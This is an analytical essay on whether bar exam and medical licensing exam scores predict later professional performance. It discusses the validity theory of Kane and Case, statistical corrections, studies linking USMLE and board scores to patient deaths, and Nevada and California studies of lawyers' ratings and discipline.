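*Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a state's choice of pass mark also affects the racial and ethnic make-up of the legal profession. A high mark would be easier to defend if there were evidence that it protected clients. Kane warns that more mastery of the tested skills doesn't necessarily make someone a better lawyer once they have enough for entry-level work, so a state that raises the mark past that point may exclude people without benefiting clients.

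### What kind of evidence a pass needs

In a 2009 column in The Bar Examiner, Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, wrote that the bar exam is meant to establish whether candidates can apply their knowledge and skills to legal problems on the day they sit it. She was answering a complaint that nobody had studied whether scores predict success as a lawyer, which she said the exam isn't meant to do. Colleges and law schools use admission tests to forecast grades, she wrote, so researchers can check those forecasts against grades. For a licensing exam, the right check is whether the questions cover what a new lawyer needs to know.

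The testing profession agrees with her. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three professional associations, define validity as how far evidence and theory support the intended interpretation of the scores. According to a passage Kane quotes, validating a licensing exam depends mainly on judgements that it "adequately represents the content domain" of the occupation. *Sometimes Bogsat Is Just Not Enough* (Case, 2012) reproduces another standard, that developers should justify the content by its importance for job performance. Under this approach, the main evidence for the exam is NCBE's survey of lawyers and the judgements of the committee that cut down the survey's list of tasks.

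Kane treats validity as a chain of inferences from a candidate's answers to a conclusion about her readiness for practice. If any inference is doubtful, so is the conclusion. Testing specialists commonly name four links: scoring (from her answers to a score), generalization (from the score to how she would do on all questions of the same kind), extrapolation (from exam questions to a lawyer's work) and decision (from her level of competence to a licence).

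NCBE has good evidence for scoring and generalization. Its evidence for extrapolation consists of the survey, the blueprint and lawyers' opinions that the questions resemble the work.

Kane advises keeping the claims modest, because a modest claim needs less evidence. On his reading, a pass means only that someone has knowledge and skills a lawyer needs. It doesn't mean that she will be a good lawyer, and a higher score doesn't mean that she will be a better one. A lawyer who knows no contract law will harm her clients, but knowing it doesn't keep her from being lazy or dishonest. *Testing Basics* (2017), a brief on the bar exam, takes the same position.

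The National Conference of Bar Examiners' 2026 report on the NextGen exam says a passing score "represents readiness for entry-level practice". The report bases this claim on the purpose of a licence, a survey, the exam blueprint, the question templates and the scoring. None of these steps involves watching a lawyer work. The report also cites "outcome-based validation" in support of the pass mark, but the outcomes are pass rates at different marks, not what happened to clients.

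Even Kane's modest claim includes a prediction about practice, that people who score below the pass mark will have "substantial difficulties performing adequately in practice". The content of the exam makes it plausible that someone who scores close to zero on contracts would be a danger to clients. It doesn't show that the difficulties begin anywhere near 266, or that people who just miss that score lack legal knowledge rather than speed or money for a preparation course. Answering those questions requires studying lawyers.

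Critics of the bar exam make that demand and also attack its content. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) argues that the exam makes candidates memorize hundreds of rules they will never use, yet licenses people who can't interview a client. It adds that the profession can't justify the racial disparities in the results, since nobody has shown that the exam measures minimum competence. Merritt, Kaufman and Curcio, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, make a similar complaint about what a written exam leaves out and add that the existing one has become a test of candidates' resources.

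Critics of the bar exam's content accept the test-makers' own standard and argue that the exam falls short of it. The NextGen exam addresses part of that complaint. The other complaint, that nobody has checked the scores against lawyers' work, would apply even to an exam with perfect content. The exam may be valid without such a check, but when a state keeps thousands of people out of a profession each year, it is reasonable to expect the state to show that the exam protects people.

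### Why later work is hard to measure

Case and Kane argue that prediction is impractical as well as beside the point, and their argument that it is impractical is stronger. To check scores against lawyers' work, a researcher needs a measure of how well each lawyer does the job. Income and awards are easy to count but reflect the kind of law someone practises as much as how well she practises it. Kane notes that disciplinary records depend more on character than on the competence an exam measures, and most lawyers have none. Supervisors' ratings are a better measure, but some supervisors are strict and others generous, and each sees only part of a lawyer's work.

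Ratings of real work depend partly on chance, as essay scores on an exam do. Kane cites a study by J. P. Hubbard of medical students at patients' bedsides. When two observers rated the same student, each with a different patient, their ratings agreed no more often than expected by chance. If a single rating of practice is that noisy, even a perfect exam couldn't predict it.

Confounding is a separate problem. Graduates with high scores tend to get jobs at firms with better training, closer supervision and richer clients, so their work might be better even if the exam measured nothing useful. In medicine the bias can go the other way if the strongest doctors work at hospitals that take the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded, such as the patient's age or the size of the firm.

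Poor results would also be hard to interpret. Case points out that if many licensed lawyers turned out to be incompetent, the exam might be measuring the right thing with the pass mark set too low. Other lawyers fail their clients because they drink or miss deadlines, which no one could have predicted from an exam on torts.

Case and Kane are only partly right to object that people who fail never practise and so can't be compared with people who pass. States have different pass marks, so some lawyers who scored 266 work in New York but would have failed in Pennsylvania, and when Washington lowered its mark, it opened the profession to people who had already failed there. Comparing these lawyers with colleagues who scored just above the higher mark would be a fairly direct test of whether that mark protected anyone. There are few such lawyers, and the two groups would have similar scores,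 so a study would have to be large to detect anything but a big difference.

Most studies just correlate exam scores with a measure of professional practice among people who have licences. Noise in the practice measure pulls this correlation towards zero, and so does the absence of the weakest candidates, which is known as range restriction. Similarly, height helps a great deal at basketball in the general population, but it is a much weaker predictor of who plays best among professionals, who are all tall. Psychologists have standard corrections for both noise and range restriction.

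The first formula removes the effect of noise in the practice measure. If r is the observed correlation and r_yy is the reliability of the practice measure, the correlation with a noise-free version of it would be:

r_c = r / √r_yy

Researchers could correct for noise in the exam scores in the same way, but they shouldn't do so when judging a licensing exam, because boards make decisions using the noisy scores.

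The range-restriction formula estimates what the correlation would be if everyone who sat the exam had gone on to practise. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those with licences:

R = u·r_c / √(1 + (u² − 1)·r_c²)

This follows from assuming that, at every score, an extra point on the exam goes with the same improvement in practice, and lawyers' practice varies by the same amount around that trend. Among licensed lawyers, scores account for a share r_c² of the variance in practice, and everything else accounts for 1 − r_c². Multiplying the spread of scores by u multiplies the first part by u² and leaves the second unchanged. Scores then account for u²r_c² / (u²r_c² + 1 − r_c²) of the variance, and the square root of this share is R.

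Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.15 between exam scores and supervisors' ratings. The ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the standard deviation of exam scores is 1.5 times as large among all candidates as among those who are licensed, roughly as happens when a little over a third of candidates fail. Correcting for the unreliability of the ratings gives 0.15 / √0.5, or 0.21. Correcting for range restriction then gives (1.5 × 0.21) / √(1 + 1.25 × 0.21²), or about 0.31.

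The correlation doubles but is still modest. If scores and quality of practice both follow bell curves, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above another would be the better practitioner about 59% of the time with a correlation of 0.31, and about 54% of the time with a correlation of 0.15.

Corrected correlations can mislead, most often because the researcher has guessed the reliability. If the researcher in this example had assumed a reliability of 0.25 for the ratings, the corrected correlation would have been 0.43, and if she had assumed 0.8, it would have been 0.25. Assuming a less reliable practice measure therefore gives a better result for the exam. The corrections also magnify chance error. In a sample of 100 lawyers, an observed correlation of 0.15 is compatible with anything from about −0.05 to 0.34, and after both corrections that range becomes −0.10 to 0.63.

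The formulas also do not remove bias. If supervisors rate people partly on charm, dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability gives a better estimate of how well the exam predicts competence and charm together. If high scorers get better ratings because they work at better firms, the corrections enlarge that effect along with any real link between scores and competence. The range-restriction formula also assumes that only the exam decided who is missing from the data, but some people who passed never practised, some failed the character inquiry, and many who failed once passed later.

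Kane's view of competence also contradicts the assumption that every extra point matters equally. If knowledge of the law matters a great deal up to some minimum and very little beyond it, the correlation among licensed lawyers will be close to zero, and will stay close to zero after correction, even if the exam keeps out people who would have done harm. A useless exam would produce the same result, and researchers can tell the two cases apart only by following people who scored below the mark and practised anyway.

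## Doctors' exam scores and what happens to their patients

Medicine is the easiest profession in which to check exam scores against later work, because hospitals record who was in charge of each patient and whether the patient died. Several teams, mostly using American data, have matched these records to doctors' exam scores. They agree that high scorers' patients are slightly less likely to die, but they have had more trouble showing why.

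### Deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals

The first such study covered only doctors who had trained abroad. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) matched these doctors' scores on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, the USMLE's multiple-choice exam on patient care, to 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. About a decade after the exam, the lower scorers' patients were more likely to die. Facts crammed the week before an exam don't last ten years, so the scores must reflect something more durable about the doctors, or about the careers that the scores led to.

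Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2024) did a larger study of this kind in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care*. They included American graduates and averaged each doctor's scores on all three Steps. Their records covered 196,881 stays in Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019, under 1,765 doctors, for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. After they adjusted for other differences, each additional standard deviation in exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.99). Because deaths were uncommon, the risk of death was also about 6% lower. The confidence interval means that the data fit reasonably well with odds anywhere from 1% to 10% lower.

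Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same records with a model that accounts for similarities among patients of the same doctor and among patients in the same hospital. They kept every stay that ended in a death and one randomly chosen stay for each patient who survived, which left 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. The odds ratio for death was again 0.94 for each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.99. In this sample 2.7% of patients died in hospital, so a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher would have about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

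The new model also shows how much of the variation in deaths a doctor's exam could possibly explain. It divides the variation into a part between doctors, σ²_d, a part between hospitals, σ²_h, and a part between individual patients, which this type of model fixes at π²/3, or about 3.29. The doctors' share is:

σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_h + π²/3) = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29) = 5%

By the same formula, hospitals account for 12% and patients for the remaining 83%. Whether someone with pneumonia dies depends mostly on how old and how ill she was on arrival, and her hospital matters more than her doctor.

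After this model adjusts for recorded differences between patients, a patient's odds of dying are about 56% higher with a doctor who is one standard deviation worse than average, but only about 6% higher with a doctor who scored one standard deviation lower on the USMLE. On these figures, exam scores account for roughly 2% of the differences between doctors, a correlation of about 0.14. If two doctors scored one standard deviation apart, the higher scorer would have the lower death rate about 54% of the time.

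That probably understates how well the exam predicts patient outcomes. Some of the apparent difference between doctors comes from unrecorded differences in how sick their patients were, which no exam could predict. Range restriction also weakens the link, because the data exclude anyone who never passed the USMLE. But even a correlation of 0.3 would leave most of the variation among licensed doctors unexplained.

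### A board exam and the supervisors' ratings

The best-designed study uses an optional specialist certification exam, not the licensing exam. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who work full time looking after hospital inpatients. They finished residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, between 2016 and 2018. The study looks at 455,120 hospital stays from 2017 to 2019 by their patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

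Gray and colleagues had two measures of each doctor from about the same point in her career. One was her score on the American Board of Internal Medicine's exam. The other was her milestone rating, made up of her residency supervisors' scores at the end of training for skills ranging from medical knowledge to professionalism. The researchers could therefore test which better predicted what happened to her patients, the written exam or the judgment of people who had watched her work.

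The researchers compared doctors only with others at the same hospital, using hospital fixed effects. Advantages that all of a hospital's doctors share equally, such as excellent nurses, therefore do not affect the comparison. This deals with much of the worry that high scorers get jobs at better hospitals. Hospitalists are also a good group to study because they usually work in shifts and take whichever patients come in, so the strongest doctor is unlikely to get all the easy cases. The researchers also adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' years of experience.

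The table compares doctors in the top quarter of exam scores with those in the bottom quarter, and doctors whose supervisors rated them high overall with those rated low. The last column gives each relative difference multiplied by the average rate in the study, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Average per 1,000 stays | Relative difference | Difference per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
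| Exam score: deaths within 7 days | 35 | 8.0% lower | 2.8 fewer (1.1 to 4.6 fewer) |
| Exam score: deaths within 30 days | 88 | 3.5% lower | 3.1 fewer (0.4 to 5.9 fewer) |
| Exam score: readmissions within 7 days | 56 | 9.3% lower | 5.2 fewer (3.2 to 7.3 fewer) |
| Supervisors' rating: deaths within 7 days | 35 | 2.7% higher | 0.9 more (1.8 fewer to 3.7 more) |

If the doctor's ability is the reason for the difference, choosing a top-quarter doctor over a bottom-quarter one would thus prevent a first-week death for about one patient in 360. The number of deaths more than doubles between day 7 and day 30, but the gap between the two groups of doctors hardly grows. The average stay was only 3.6 days, so most of those later deaths probably happened after the patient had left the hospitalist's care.

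The difference in readmissions had disappeared by day 30. Perhaps the higher-scoring doctors only postponed some readmissions. But a difference of 5 readmissions per 1,000 would be just 3% of the 30-day rate of 166 per 1,000, and the study might have missed one that small.

These effects are too small to see in one doctor's record. The average hospitalist in the study had 66 Medicare stays, of which about two ended in death within a week. The difference between the bottom and top quarters of exam scores amounts to about a fifth of a death per doctor. Over about 114,000 stays, a quarter of those in the study, it amounts to about 320 deaths.

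The Pennsylvania estimate looks larger on the same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. An 8% difference between the quarters is then about 3% per standard deviation, half the Pennsylvania figure. Better hospitals hiring higher scorers could explain part of the gap, because Abulela and colleagues adjusted for differences between hospitals but did not compare only doctors within the same hospital. The studies also differ in their exams, patients and definitions of death, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

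Supervisors' ratings didn't predict any of the outcomes that Gray and colleagues measured, including deaths, readmissions and length of stay. This was true of both the overall rating and the rating for medical knowledge, which covers the same ground as the exam. The interval for the overall rating is wide and includes a 5% reduction in deaths, so the ratings may have some value that the study was too small to detect. But the exam probably predicted deaths better. The estimate was 8.0% fewer deaths for high exam scores and 2.7% more for high overall ratings, and the gap is a little more than twice its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent.

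That result is surprising, because supervisors see a resident treat real patients for years, while the exam consists of written questions. The difference may be that everyone who takes the exam faces the same standard, while each residency programme has its own supervisors. Doctors at one hospital often trained in different places, so a high rating for one may mean the same as a middling rating for another. Supervisors may also hesitate to give a low rating to a resident who is about to leave after working with them for three years.

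In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the exam board's announcement of the results, the study's lead author Bradley Gray says that a good standardized exam can give more meaningful feedback than subjective judgements of competence, "regardless of how well constructed" they are. His study tested only one rating system, against a handful of outcomes. Supervisors also rate professionalism, and a resident who is rude to nurses or careless with patients' families may have no more patient deaths than other residents.

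Exam scores usually agree poorly with supervisors' ratings. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* describes a systematic review that found minimal correlation between USMLE scores and supervisors' ratings of interns across several specialties. In internal medicine, Step 1 scores were unrelated to milestone ratings in the first year of residency. In emergency medicine, residents with higher Step 2 scores got marginally better ratings. A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which of them is wrong, though critics of the USMLE usually take findings like these as evidence against the exam. When Gray and colleagues checked both exam scores and supervisors' ratings against patients' deaths, the ratings were the weaker predictor.

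### Complaints and discipline

Patient deaths are a poor measure of doctors who never work in a hospital, so some researchers have used complaints and disciplinary records instead. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination*, Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) found that doctors who scored lower on Canada's exam, in which candidates dealt with actors playing patients, later drew more complaints. Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) reported that scores on Canada's qualifying exams predicted the quality of care doctors later gave.

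The Canadian result on complaints doesn't transfer easily to American doctors because the USMLE no longer includes a Clinical Skills exam. Patients often complain about how a doctor spoke to them, which is hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

*Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice* (Cuddy, Young and colleagues, 2017) found that US state medical boards were less likely to discipline doctors who had scored higher. A British study, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance at MRCGP and MRCP(UK) assessments*, found much the same for two postgraduate exams, the MRCGP for family doctors and the MRCP(UK) for hospital physicians.

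Doctors with lower exam scores are more likely to be disciplined, which is surprising because many cases involve dishonesty, drinking or sexual misconduct, and medical knowledge doesn't prevent these. One explanation is that doing well on the exams takes years of steady work, and people who can manage that are also less likely to get into trouble later. If so, the exams measure conscientiousness as well as knowledge, and a licensing board might value both. Another is that high scorers get jobs with better support and fewer temptations. Discipline is also rare, even among low scorers, so a board that used scores to identify future offenders would be wrong about most of the doctors it picked.

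### What else could explain the link

Researchers who work for the organizations that own the exams did most of the American studies. Researchers at NBME, the testing body behind the USMLE, conducted the 2025 Pennsylvania study, and Alex Mechaber, the USMLE's vice president, co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 papers. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, though his co-authors include Bruce Landon of Harvard Medical School. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a review of the 2024 Pennsylvania paper on a medical education blog, candidates' exam fees paid for that study.

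The blog's author worries that researchers make many small decisions about which patients to leave out and what to adjust for, and may lean towards the answer they want without noticing. He doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. In an experiment he cites, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. When the upper end of an interval is 0.99, as in the Pennsylvania studies, a few different choices could make the result disappear.

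Abulela and colleagues' reanalysis partly addresses this, because a different statistical model gave the same estimate. But it used the same records, and two of the 2024 authors also worked on it. The paper lists no conflicts of interest, and its data are not available to other researchers. The simplest remedy would be for NBME to let an outside team analyse the matched records, with the names removed.

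Some of the choices do look odd. The 2024 study left out patients who were transferred between hospitals. Small hospitals transfer the patients they can't handle, so leaving those patients out can make small hospitals look safer than they are. It also left out doctors who described themselves as hospitalists, although it was a study of hospital deaths. (Gray and colleagues studied only hospitalists, so the Pennsylvania work and theirs at least cover different doctors.)

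The results for other characteristics in the same models are also reasons for doubt. By the blog's account, the 2024 paper found 18% lower odds of death for patients of female doctors, a bigger difference than a standard deviation on the exam makes. Abulela and colleagues, who used the same records and name women as the baseline, report an odds ratio of 0.87 for the doctor's sex, which would mean that men's patients did better. One of the accounts has probably mislabelled a category. In the 2025 model, patients of international graduates had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, again a bigger difference than a standard deviation on the exam makes. Either these characteristics matter that much, or they stand in for something missing from the models, and exam scores could be standing in for something too.

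The records name one attending physician for each stay, but a stroke patient's outcome also depends on the emergency department, a neurologist, a radiologist, the night staff and perhaps an intensive care team. The Sheriff of Sodium thinks this undermines the whole effort to link exam scores to patient outcomes. *Decoupling* similarly calls it an oversimplification to attribute a patient's outcome to one doctor's score.

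Teamwork makes a doctor's effect harder to measure, but it can't easily produce a false one. If the records sometimes name the wrong doctor at random, high and low scorers' death rates move closer together, and the true link is stronger than the measured one. A false link would require a systematic difference, such as high scorers having better colleagues. Comparing doctors within one hospital removes much of this bias, but a hospital's best doctors may also work on its best wards. Teamwork may even be part of how knowledge helps, since knowing when to call a cardiologist is a skill. In Gray and colleagues' study, top-quarter doctors asked for 2.4% more specialist consultations, about one extra for every 40 patients.

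The hardest objection to answer is that the scores shape doctors' careers. The USMLE was meant only for licensing, but residency programmes came to use it to choose trainees. *The US Residency Selection Process After the United States Medical Licensing Examination* cites a 2020 survey in which 90% of programme directors considered Step 1 scores when they decided whom to interview, and 55% had a target score. A student with a high score could get into a better programme, learn more there and end up with a better job. Her patients might then do better because of an exam that had measured nothing useful about her. (USMLE stopped reporting numerical Step 1 scores in 2022, so researchers will be able to see whether scores predict less well now that programmes rely on them less.)

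If a student scores well because she went to a good medical school, a licensing board can still use her score as a sign that she will be a good doctor, even if the score isn't the cause. But if she becomes a good doctor because her score got her into a better residency, the exam helps create the link that seems to justify it. Gray and colleagues' design doesn't rule out this second possibility, since two doctors in the same hospital may have trained in very different residencies.

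Defenders and critics also read the size of the effect differently. Norcini and colleagues compared it to the benefit of low-dose aspirin, which doctors routinely recommend to people who have had a heart attack or stroke. The Sheriff of Sodium points out that for two-thirds of doctors the difference in deaths is about 0.2 percentage points, and that an extra standard deviation on the exam shortened the average stay by less than two hours. Both descriptions are accurate. Aspirin is worth taking because it costs almost nothing and millions of people take it, and the same reasoning supports the exam as an inexpensive check on a whole profession. It does little to justify a hospital choosing one applicant over another for scoring ten points higher, or a patient wanting to know a doctor's score.

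### Whether requiring the exam makes care safer

All these studies compare doctors who have taken an exam, so they don't show what would happen if the exam weren't required. After the General Medical Council, the UK's medical regulator, announced plans for a national licensing exam, a British team reviewed the evidence on this question in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016). They searched for papers published from 2005 to April 2015 on exams that doctors and other health workers must pass to practise. Of the 73 papers that met their criteria, only 24 contained any evidence that the exams were valid. The rest were opinion or description.

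Archer and colleagues accepted that scores are associated with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but they found no evidence that patients had done better because a country introduced an exam. Nobody had compared care before and after an exam was introduced, or used a country without one as a control. Archer and colleagues also noted that high scorers get better jobs in better institutions, and the institutions may account for part of the results. Later studies have greatly strengthened the evidence that scores are related to deaths, but they don't show whether introducing an exam improves care.

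An exam can make care safer by keeping people out. That effect may be small in the United States, where, as Archer and colleagues note, nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes. Suppose that, without the exam, doctors who now can't pass would treat 5% of hospital patients and would score 2.5 standard deviations below the average licensed doctor. If the Pennsylvania link between scores and deaths held at scores that low, about 31 of every 1,000 of their patients would die in hospital, compared with 27 for other doctors. The overall death rate would rise by about 0.2 per 1,000, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes over time.

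The real figure could be much higher. The link may steepen near the bottom, since someone who can't pass after four attempts may lack knowledge that every doctor needs, and these studies didn't follow such people into practice. Abulela and colleagues also chose not to look for a threshold score at which the risk of death changes. Their model assumes that each extra point brings the same improvement, so it can't show whether deaths rise sharply below the pass mark or whether the risk changes gradually and the mark is arbitrary. But Kane's view that extra knowledge hardly matters past the minimum doesn't fit easily with the Pennsylvania data, in which everyone had passed and higher scores still went with fewer deaths.

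An exam can also change what people learn before they take it. When the USMLE introduced its Clinical Skills exam, more than a third of the medical educators who answered one survey said their schools had changed the content or emphasis of their courses. If students learn to examine patients properly because they know they will be tested on it, the exam does some good even if everybody passes. Comparing licensed doctors with high and low scores can't detect this benefit, because both groups share it.

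Exams also exclude some doctors and put off others. Archer and colleagues describe two British studies of doctors from abroad who had qualified through the UK's test for them. These doctors did worse than British graduates in later specialist exams and in reviews of their training, and those with lower scores on the entry test did worst. The researchers who ran the studies suggested raising the pass mark or changing the test, but acknowledged that a higher standard might leave Britain short of doctors. Turning away a slightly below-average applicant doesn't make a hospital safer if it then can't fill a night shift.

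Researchers could test the effect of requiring the USMLE's Clinical Skills exam by comparing patient complaints about doctors who qualified just before the exam ended, and had to pass it, with complaints about those who qualified just after. The pandemic disrupted medical training in the same years, so a difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, but Canadian doctors or American nurses who trained at the time might serve as a comparison.

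## Lawyers' exam scores and how well they practise

Law has no outcome measure comparable to hospital death records. A client can lose with an excellent lawyer, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble for thirty years. Researchers comparing bar exam scores with how well lawyers practise have therefore relied on disciplinary records and on ratings by people who know the lawyers' work. A few have studied lawyers licensed without taking the exam.

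### Nevada's new lawyers and the people who rated them

The most direct study, *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024), began with the 1,414 lawyers who took Nevada's bar exam between 2014 and February 2020 and then joined the state's bar. The State Bar supplied each lawyer's marks from their first attempt, so the data include people who failed at first and passed later. In September 2021 the researchers emailed all 1,414, offering a $10 gift card and some credit towards their required annual training, and got usable replies from 524 (37%).

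They asked each of these lawyers to name two supervisors, two peers and one judge who could assess her. The raters used a list of 26 skills that Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck drew up from interviews at Berkeley's law school and tested on its former students. Each skill has a scale from 1 to 5, with examples of the behaviour that earns each mark, so that two raters mean roughly the same thing by a 3. The lawyers could also rate themselves on five of the skills.

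Raters who gave a lawyer high marks for one skill tended to give her high marks for the rest, so the researchers combined the 26 marks into one rating for each type of rater. They take this pattern as a sign that the list of skills measures one thing, effectiveness as a lawyer. The same pattern would appear if raters gave lawyers they liked high marks for everything. Supervisors, peers and judges agreed with one another only modestly.

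The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for lawyers who passed at the first attempt, and for lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher. The figures allow for age, sex, race, time since the exam and survey wave. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Rater | Passed first time | Whole exam, +1 SD | Multiple choice, +1 SD | Performance tasks, +1 SD |
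|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herself | 0.05 | 0.05* | 0.10* | 0 |
| Peers | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisors | 0.25* | 0.10* | 0.10* | 0 |
| Judges | 0.30 | 0.20* | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that scores have "little relationship" with effectiveness and that the effects have almost no practical significance.

### How weak the link is

Scott and colleagues' conclusion that the effects are small depends partly on how they present the numbers. They convert each change to a percentage by dividing it by five, the top of the rating scale. A rise of 0.20 in judges' ratings becomes 4%, and a rise of 0.10 in supervisors' ratings becomes 2%. But the lowest possible rating is 1, so the scale spans only four points, and nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5. As a share of that two-point range, 0.20 is 10%. Scott and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range but still call the effects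 small.

0.20 is better compared with the differences between lawyers, whose ratings of themselves had a standard deviation of 0.44. If judges' ratings were spread about as widely, 0.20 would be nearly half a standard deviation. But judges sometimes gave much lower marks than the lawyers gave themselves, so judges' ratings probably varied more, and 0.20 is probably a smaller fraction of their standard deviation.

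Scott and colleagues also report that the exam by itself explains at most 12% of the variation in ratings from any type of rater. The highest correlation in the study is therefore about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), more than double the correlation of roughly 0.14 between doctors' exam scores and the differences in their patients' death rates in Pennsylvania. With a correlation of 0.35, a lawyer who scored one standard deviation above another would get the better rating about 60% of the time.

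The 0.35 is the highest of several estimates, though, so it is probably partly due to chance. Peers' ratings were unrelated to scores. "Little relationship" fairly describes the results for peers and for the lawyers' own ratings, but it understates those for judges and supervisors.

Most of the flaws in the data would make the link between exam scores and effectiveness look weaker than it is. Lawyers whose careers are going badly are less likely to answer a survey about their effectiveness, and those who do answer can choose a supervisor who likes them to rate their work. Both keep poor ratings out of the data. A judge may have seen the lawyer in court only twice, so her rating is noisy. Everyone in the study eventually passed the exam, which restricts the range of scores, as it does for doctors.

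Other flaws would exaggerate the link. Supervisors often know that a new lawyer failed the exam the first time, because she couldn't take on her own cases for months, and they may think less of her for it. High scorers may also get better jobs, as in medicine. The net effect of these biases can't be calculated, but a true correlation of zero, or much above 0.4, would be surprising.

The evidence that best supports Scott and colleagues comes from the 84 lawyers who failed on their first attempt. Each type of rater gave about half of them average or better ratings. If scores and ratings follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.35, only about 29% of the lowest-scoring 16% of candidates should be rated that well. With a correlation of 0.2, about 38% should be. The observed share of about half therefore suggests a correlation weaker than 0.35.

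Two facts qualify this finding. Nevada's pass mark in 2018 was one of the highest in the country, at least 140 on the 200-point scale, equivalent to 280 on the old Uniform Bar Examination. Some of the 84 who failed would have passed comfortably in New York, where the mark was 266. Supervisors also rated lawyers who passed first time a quarter of a point higher than those who failed. If half of those who failed were rated average or better, a few of the others may have been rated very poorly. An exam of minimum competence ought to produce that pattern, but 84 people are too few to establish it.

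The performance tasks look most like a junior lawyer's work, but they explained at most 3% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 10% for multiple choice. Among the parts with more than one question, only the essays had a weaker link with the ratings. Low reliability may account for some of the gap between the performance tasks and multiple choice. If one task has a reliability of 0.30, two together have a reliability of only 0.46. Dividing the tasks' correlation of 0.17 by the square root of 0.46 raises it to 0.25, compared with about 0.32 for multiple choice. Chance clearly affects these figures, since a single essay on legal ethics explained up to 7% of the variation and the full set of seven essays explained no more than 2%.

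The medical studies came mostly from people who work for the exams' owners, but the interests here are more mixed. The co-authors include a member of Nevada's board of bar examiners and David Faigman, a California law dean who had argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that his state's exam failed too many graduates.

### Discipline

State bars can reprimand, suspend or, in the worst cases, disbar lawyers who mistreat their clients. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar from 1975 to 2016. Only 2.7% had any record of discipline. Almost no lawyers were disciplined in their first ten years of practice, but by 35 years about 5% had a record.

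California does not publish individual scores, so Anderson and Muller estimated them. They took the typical admission-test scores of students at each law school and converted them into an expected bar exam score. Every graduate of a school therefore has the same estimate. They then fitted a formula for the probability p that a lawyer with estimated score s, on the 200-point scale, has a disciplinary record after t years:

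p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 15.98 − 0.138s − 0.186t + 0.0016st

For a lawyer who scored 144, California's pass mark at the time, the estimated risk of being disciplined within 35 years of admission is 8.8%. At 155, roughly the average score of people who pass first time, the risk is 3.7%. At 133, which is New York's pass mark on this scale and a mark that law school deans had proposed for California, it is 19%. Anderson and Muller conclude that lowering the mark would admit lawyers with a much higher risk of discipline, though they say they aren't claiming that low scores cause discipline.

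The 19% figure describes graduates of schools with an estimated average of 133. Those graduates had to reach California's full pass mark before they could practise, so none of them was licensed with a score of 133. Anderson and Muller recognize this and suspect that the risk for people who really scored 133 would be higher still. But schools also differ in the kind of work their graduates do. If graduates of low-ranked schools more often work alone for individual clients, who complain more than companies do, the formula would show a link even if scores had no effect on conduct.

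Their second test avoids estimated scores. People who pass in July join the California bar in December, and most of them are taking the exam for the first time. People who pass in February join in June, and more than half have failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group and 9.1% of the June group had a disciplinary record. Anderson and Muller's figures imply that first-time passers made up about 90% of the December group and 40% of the June group. Writing f for the rate among first-time passers and r for the rate among repeaters:

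0.9f + 0.1r = 4.7%

0.4f + 0.6r = 9.1%

The solution is f = 3.8% and r = 12.6%, so repeaters were about three times as likely to face public discipline, though nearly nine in ten of them went 35 years without it. The shares come from 2018 exams, but the lawyers qualified around 1981, so the true figures could be somewhat different.

Other states show the same pattern. Scott and colleagues report that Jeffrey Kinsler studied 7,256 Tennessee lawyers and found that those who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on the first. The link was strongest early in their careers, and it held for discipline over incompetence or lack of diligence, which includes failing to keep clients informed. In a Connecticut study that Anderson and Muller cite, failing the exam predicted discipline even after the researchers controlled for the findings of the character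 inquiry. The link was no longer statistically significant once they also controlled for law school rank and grades, which Anderson and Muller attribute to the overlap between grades and exam scores. A licensing board might therefore ask what the exam adds, since every applicant already has a transcript.

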